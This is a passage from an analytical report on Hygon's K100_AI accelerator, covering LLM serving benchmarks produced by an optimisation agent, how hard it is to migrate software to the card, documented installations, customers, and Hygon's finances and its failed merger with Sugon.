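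Developers constantly update serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang, and chip companies maintain modified copies, known as forks, for their own hardware. A new model may run in the original program but fail in the fork because the fork lacks a recent change or handles kernels differently. For the K100_AI, the agent began with a manufacturer's fork of SGLang for the newer BW1000 and used the original SGLang as a reference, so it had to reconcile differences between the two versions of the program and between the two cards.

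MetaInfer keeps a map of the operations in the model and the ways to carry out each one on the card. It marks each option as working, blocked, slow or unknown, and updates the map after every build or test. It first writes code until every operation has a working option, then looks for faster replacements. To save computing time, it tries changes on a single card before moving to larger configurations. It keeps a faster kernel only if the complete service speeds up, since gains in an isolated test can disappear once the cards have to communicate and share memory. The agent may not alter the model's weights.

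Chen and colleagues report two workloads on the K100_AI:

| Workload | Measure | First working version | Final version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128k tokens of context, one user | TPOT | 112.70 ms | 42.57 ms | 2.65× |
| | TTFT | 187.4 s | 140.1 s | 1.34× |
| 32k tokens of context, eight users | TPOT | 195.96 ms | 108.56 ms | 1.81× |
| | TTFT | 267.9 s | 204.5 s | 1.31× |

In the final version, a single user receives about 23 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, but first waits two minutes and twenty seconds while the system processes the prompt at roughly 900 tokens per second. With eight users, each gets about 9 tokens per second after a wait of nearly three and a half minutes. These delays would be tolerable for summarising long documents overnight but frustrating in a conversation, though the prompts are far longer than those of an ordinary chat.

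The final version also scored 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores make a serious numerical fault unlikely. The paper has no scores for the same model on other hardware, so a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

The speedups measure how much the agent improved on the first version that answered correctly, not how the card compares with NVIDIA's. Such a version often contains slow stopgap fixes. If this baseline had been twice as slow, the same final result would have counted as a 5.3-fold speedup in TPOT instead of 2.65. The paper also omits the number of K100_AI cards used, so readers can't calculate the speed per card.

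Chen and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on NVIDIA's A800. With eight users, the A800 system had a TPOT of 33.92 milliseconds, less than a third of the K100_AI's 108.56. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the A800's prompts were 2,000 tokens long and the K100_AI's context was 32,000, and longer contexts mean more work for every token. The team may well have a closer match, since it tested the A800 on 45 workloads with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. But the paper reports only four of them individually, all with prompts of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens.

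The percentage gains on the two chips are not comparable either. On the A800, the agent reduced TPOT by 6.74% on average, starting from code that other developers had already published for that generation of NVIDIA chips. TTFT got worse in most workloads. The K100_AI's gains were larger probably because its starting code was much less optimized.

### Is there any direct test against NVIDIA?

Hygon's X-ray test and Sugon's molecular simulations, described earlier, come closest, but neither company named the card it used, so the results can't be attributed to the K100_AI.

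Most other speedups in Hygon's August 2025 talk are measured against CPUs. For example, Hygon (海光信息) reports that a simulation of a particle accelerator in Lanzhou took 8,100 seconds on 32 CPU cores and 370 seconds on one DCU, making the DCU about 22 times as fast. An NVIDIA card would probably also be much faster than the CPU, so this figure is little help in choosing between the two accelerators.

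According to the same talk, IHEP's developers moved the training of their language model for physicists from A100s to K100_AIs, so they should know how the two cards compare on similar work. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the cards' rated specifications are a reasonable guide to what good software might achieve, but they don't measure the performance users get.

### How easy is migration?

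Hygon's 2022 annual report described the DCU as compatible with the general "CUDA-like" environment (海光信息). The product description in the 2025 report no longer uses that phrase, but Hygon (海光信息) now claims that DTK makes applications much easier to move. It also says that 365 major models are fully adapted, covering 99% of those that are not closed. Its examples include ChatGPT, which outsiders can't install on their own cards, so Hygon may mean OpenAI's open-weight models. It doesn't define "fully adapted" or list which DCUs run which models.

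Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that handles both text and images, has a DCU version. According to a report about it on the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba, DeepSeek models run on the DCU without much adaptation, and Hygon's engineers mainly checked accuracy and improved performance.

Hygon's claim is believable for an established model built from common operations, because the PyTorch code can stay as it is and the difficult code is in libraries that Hygon has already ported. But checking accuracy and improving performance can still take considerable work. The JuZhou team ran into gradient errors, and MetaInfer's first working version took 2.65 times as long per token as its last with one user and 1.81 times as long with eight. Hygon's claim holds for users who only need the program to start, but it may not hold for those who need correct training or a responsive service.

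NVIDIA's older cards have some of the same problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of memory on the A800 because that card has no FP8 arithmetic and the available code converted entire tables of numbers at once. MetaInfer had to rewrite that operation to convert the tables piece by piece. The A800's advantage was that an outside developer had already published a version of the model for its generation of chips.

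K100_AI users have a smaller community to draw on and depend more on the vendor. Sugon's engineers helped with JuZhou, with the molecular simulations and with moving IHEP's X-ray software to the DCU. Without that support, a customer could take much longer to adapt software, especially a new model. If Hygon now prepares its software for the BW1000 first, as the SGLang fork suggests, owners of the older card will have to do more of that work themselves.

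## Who uses the K100, and how widely?

The installations with a stated number of K100 or K100_AI cards have 264 in total. The real total is almost certainly much higher, because Hygon doesn't publish unit sales and announcements of large Chinese clusters usually don't specify the card model. Research groups are the best-documented users. Hygon names tax and customs authorities, banks and telecom operators as DCU customers, but doesn't link any of them to the K100.

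### Installations that name the card

IHEP has the clearest record of K100 use. Its AI platform has four servers with eight K100_AI cards each, one with eight A800s, and one with eight L40s. All six use Intel CPUs, so buyers of Hygon's accelerator don't have to buy its processors too. By IHEP's figures, the 32 K100_AIs supply 44% of the platform's FP16 capacity. Using dense ratings for all three cards raises that share to 61%.

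IHEP also limits each user in the normal queue to 12 K100_AIs (38% of the DCUs) for two days, but only two NVIDIA cards (13% of the total). IHEP doesn't explain the limits, but operators usually ration whatever is scarcest, so the physicists probably still compete harder for the NVIDIA cards.

Sugon's platform SCNet rents DCUs to the public. In July 2024, according to *曙光超算互联网平台SCNet之国产异构加速卡DCU*, customers could rent 64 GB cards individually or in groups of four, with 110 GB of server memory for each card. The server had about 1 TB of memory, enough for nine cards at that rate, so it probably held eight. The cards are probably K100_AIs, and their 300-watt power limit is within the range reported for that model. The number of cards on SCNet is unknown.

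The 224-card cluster that trained JuZhou 1.0 is the largest on record. Its four-card servers match SCNet's bigger package, and Sugon helped with the software, so the team may have rented the cluster from Sugon. If so, the cluster overlaps with the SCNet entry below.

| User | Cards | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuZhou team, HSW Group | 224 K100_AI | Report of June 2026 | Training an image generator | Used |
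| IHEP, Beijing | 32 K100_AI | Undated | Shared AI platform | Installed |
| Author of the Qwen2.5 post | 8 K100 | Unknown | Running a small language model | Used |
| Chen and colleagues | K100_AI, number unknown | Paper of 2026 | Serving DeepSeek V4 Flash | Used |
| SCNet | Probably K100_AI, number unknown | July 2024 | Rental | Installed |
| Tsinghua University | At least 2 K100_AI | Undated | AI training and development | Requested |

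Tsinghua's entry is a purchase specification for a single server, which doesn't prove that the university bought it.

### Large clusters that don't name it

Three much larger projects may contain K100s. Ye (2026) reported in *全国高校首个GPGPU千卡集群即将落地* that Hygon and Tongji University in Shanghai would open a cluster of about a thousand cards in May 2026 for research in science and engineering. Ye called it the first of its size at a Chinese university to use general-purpose GPUs. The cards are presumably Hygon's, but Ye doesn't give the model.

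Sugon has announced the other two. In December 2025 it unveiled scaleX, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, according to DIGITIMES's *Sugon debuts scaleX, China's first physical 10,000-accelerator AI supercluster* (2025). In July 2026 it opened the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which has 100,000 cards. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Sugon 8000 as the first system of that size built entirely from Chinese technology.

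Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told China Securities Journal that the Zhengzhou system uses six kinds of Chinese chip and handles every number format from FP64 to INT8, but he didn't name the accelerator. Hygon is the obvious supplier, but the K100 is an unlikely choice because the cluster was finished in mid-2026, when the K100's successor was already on the market. Researchers at Zhengzhou's supercomputing centre ran their plasma simulation on the newer BW1000, which also makes the K100 less likely.

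Even a small share of these clusters would dwarf the 264 documented cards, so that figure says very little about how many K100s exist.

### Who buys DCUs, and why

Hygon sells mainly to server makers, which build its chips and cards into machines for the final users. Hygon's 2025 annual report says its DCUs are used in more than 20 industries and over 300 applications. It names the State Taxation Administration and the customs authority as users, along with local governments, several state-owned banks, the three big telecom operators and internet companies. The list has no quantities or card models, so it doesn't show which of these users have the K100 or how many cards they use.

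Hygon's *2024年年度报告*, the annual report for the K100's first full year on the market, says that the DCU had "completed full adaptation" with several leading internet companies. Adaptation means that the companies' software runs on the chip, which doesn't imply a large order. A year later, Hygon claimed wide use in the internet industry, but Shensuan-3 was also available by then, so this claim may have little to do with the K100.

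Chinese buyers have two strong reasons to consider a domestic accelerator. US export rules have kept them from buying the A100 freely since 2022, and their own government favours Chinese suppliers. This preference can extend well beyond the accelerator. In its specification, Tsinghua University asked for Hygon CPUs as well as Hygon cards, and for management software developed entirely in China. It also ruled out job schedulers based on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that began at Google.

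Hygon has many domestic rivals, so this preference doesn't automatically favour it. DIGITIMES, citing the *Financial Times*, names Huawei and Cambricon as companies whose chips are in official procurement programmes. It also cites a Reuters report on a China Unicom data centre in Xining that uses chips from companies including MetaX, Biren and Alibaba's T-Head. China Unicom is one of the three telecom operators that Hygon counts as customers, but DIGITIMES doesn't name Hygon as a supplier for that site.

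Hygon competes with these rivals mainly on compatibility. Yu Zhe, who runs its education business, argued at the event Ye covered that researchers lose a lot of time adapting their code when a university switches to Chinese hardware. He said the DCU runs existing code without major changes. The DCU's support for FP64 should also appeal to laboratories that want one machine for simulation and AI, although the K100's FP64 speed is unknown.

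### What Hygon's accounts show

Hygon's revenue rose from 6.01 billion yuan in 2023 to 9.16 billion in 2024 and 14.38 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 9.10 billion, 66.5% more than a year earlier, according to Hygon's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026).

None of these figures isolates the DCU, let alone the K100. In both annual reports, Hygon combines CPUs and DCUs in one product line, "high-end processors". Its table of production and sales for 2025 gives only the ratio between the two, 98.84%, and no unit numbers. The last separate DCU figure is for 2021, before the K100 existed. Any later split between CPUs and DCUs, including those in stock analysts' models, is therefore an estimate.

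The K100's generation was Hygon's newest DCU from the third quarter of 2023 until some point in 2025, so 2024 was the only full year in which it led the range. Hygon attributed its growth that year to the general-purpose computing market and the shift to Chinese products, and did not credit surging demand for AI computing until its 2025 report. This gives little reason to think that the K100 drove the 2024 growth, and by 2025 it shared the market with its successor.

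### Sugon on both sides of the sale

Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, builds servers around Hygon's chips and runs computing platforms that use them. The two brands are so closely linked that IHEP calls its cards "Sugon DCUs" in one sentence and "Hygon DCUs" in the table below it.

A sale to Sugon is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected company. Hygon can record revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker, whether or not anyone has ordered the finished server. If Sugon then installs the cards in its own platform, the final demand comes from the people who rent them, and Hygon's accounts don't show how many people do.

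In 2025 a single customer bought 8.15 billion yuan of Hygon's products, 56.7% of all sales. Hygon does not name the customer but discloses that it is a related party, meaning a company with ownership or management ties to Hygon. Sugon is the most likely candidate, since few other related parties could use so many processors. The next four customers, none of them related to Hygon, bought another 33.6%.

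Hygon says its largest customer's share rose above half because the customer bought much more than before for a "special project". This implies that the share was no more than half in 2024, or at most 4.58 billion yuan. If so, the customer's purchases grew by at least 3.57 billion yuan in 2025, over two thirds of Hygon's total growth that year. Hygon doesn't say what the project was or whether it involved DCUs, but the timing and scale would fit the 100,000-card cluster that Sugon opened the following July.

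Hygon also had real demand from outside this relationship. Its other customers spent a total of 6.23 billion yuan in 2025, and two server makers that had previously bought through distributors became large direct customers. But that total includes CPUs, which Hygon has sold for much longer than DCUs.

### The merger that failed

Hygon tried to merge with the server maker Sugon in 2025. Under the June plan, Hygon would have issued 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share, valuing Sugon at about 116 billion yuan. Sugon would have left the stock market, and Hygon would have taken over its staff, contracts and debts. Hygon had less revenue than Sugon in 2024, at 9.16 billion yuan to Sugon's 13.15 billion. Hygon argued that chip and server engineers needed to design their products together, as NVIDIA's do.

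Hygon's board voted to end the deal on 9 December 2025. It blamed the size of the transaction, the number of parties involved and a large change in market conditions since the spring. According to Caixin's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025), Hygon said the decision would not seriously affect its business or its future cooperation with Sugon.

Little changed for K100 owners, but the merger would have made Hygon's accounts more useful as evidence of demand. Companies exclude sales between their own divisions from group revenue, so a merged company could have counted a DCU as sold only when a server or a computing service reached an outside customer. Because the two companies are still separate, Hygon's deliveries to Sugon still count as sales.

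### The K100 in 2026

The K100 is no longer Hygon's newest accelerator. Shensuan-3 entered commercial use in 2025, according to Hygon's *2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案年度评估报告暨2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案*, an April 2026 plan for shareholders. Hygon spent 714 million yuan in 2025 on research into new DCU technology.

In August 2026 the Chinese cloud company UCloud added servers with Hygon's "Tianxi" accelerators to its public cloud. This is reportedly the first large-scale public-cloud deployment of the series, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026). UCloud and Hygon haven't disclosed the number of cards.

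TechNode gives no specifications for Tianxi, so its relation to the K100 is unclear. The name could cover a new chip, Shensuan-3 under another brand, or a range that includes older cards. A newer chip seems more likely, because SCNet was already renting out what were probably K100_AIs two years earlier, and a cloud company would have little reason to promote a 2023 design as new.

It is also unclear whether the K100 is still on sale, as Hygon doesn't appear to have announced an end to production. The company says it sells one generation while it tests the next and develops the one after that, which, taken literally, would mean that Shensuan-3 has replaced the K100. In practice the generations overlap. In May 2024, several months after the launch of Shensuan-2, 任 still described Shensuan-1 as in commercial use. Server makers may also have K100s left to sell. Anyone planning a new purchase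 would need a written commitment on supply and software support. The JuZhou and MetaInfer projects of 2026 show that existing owners still use the card.
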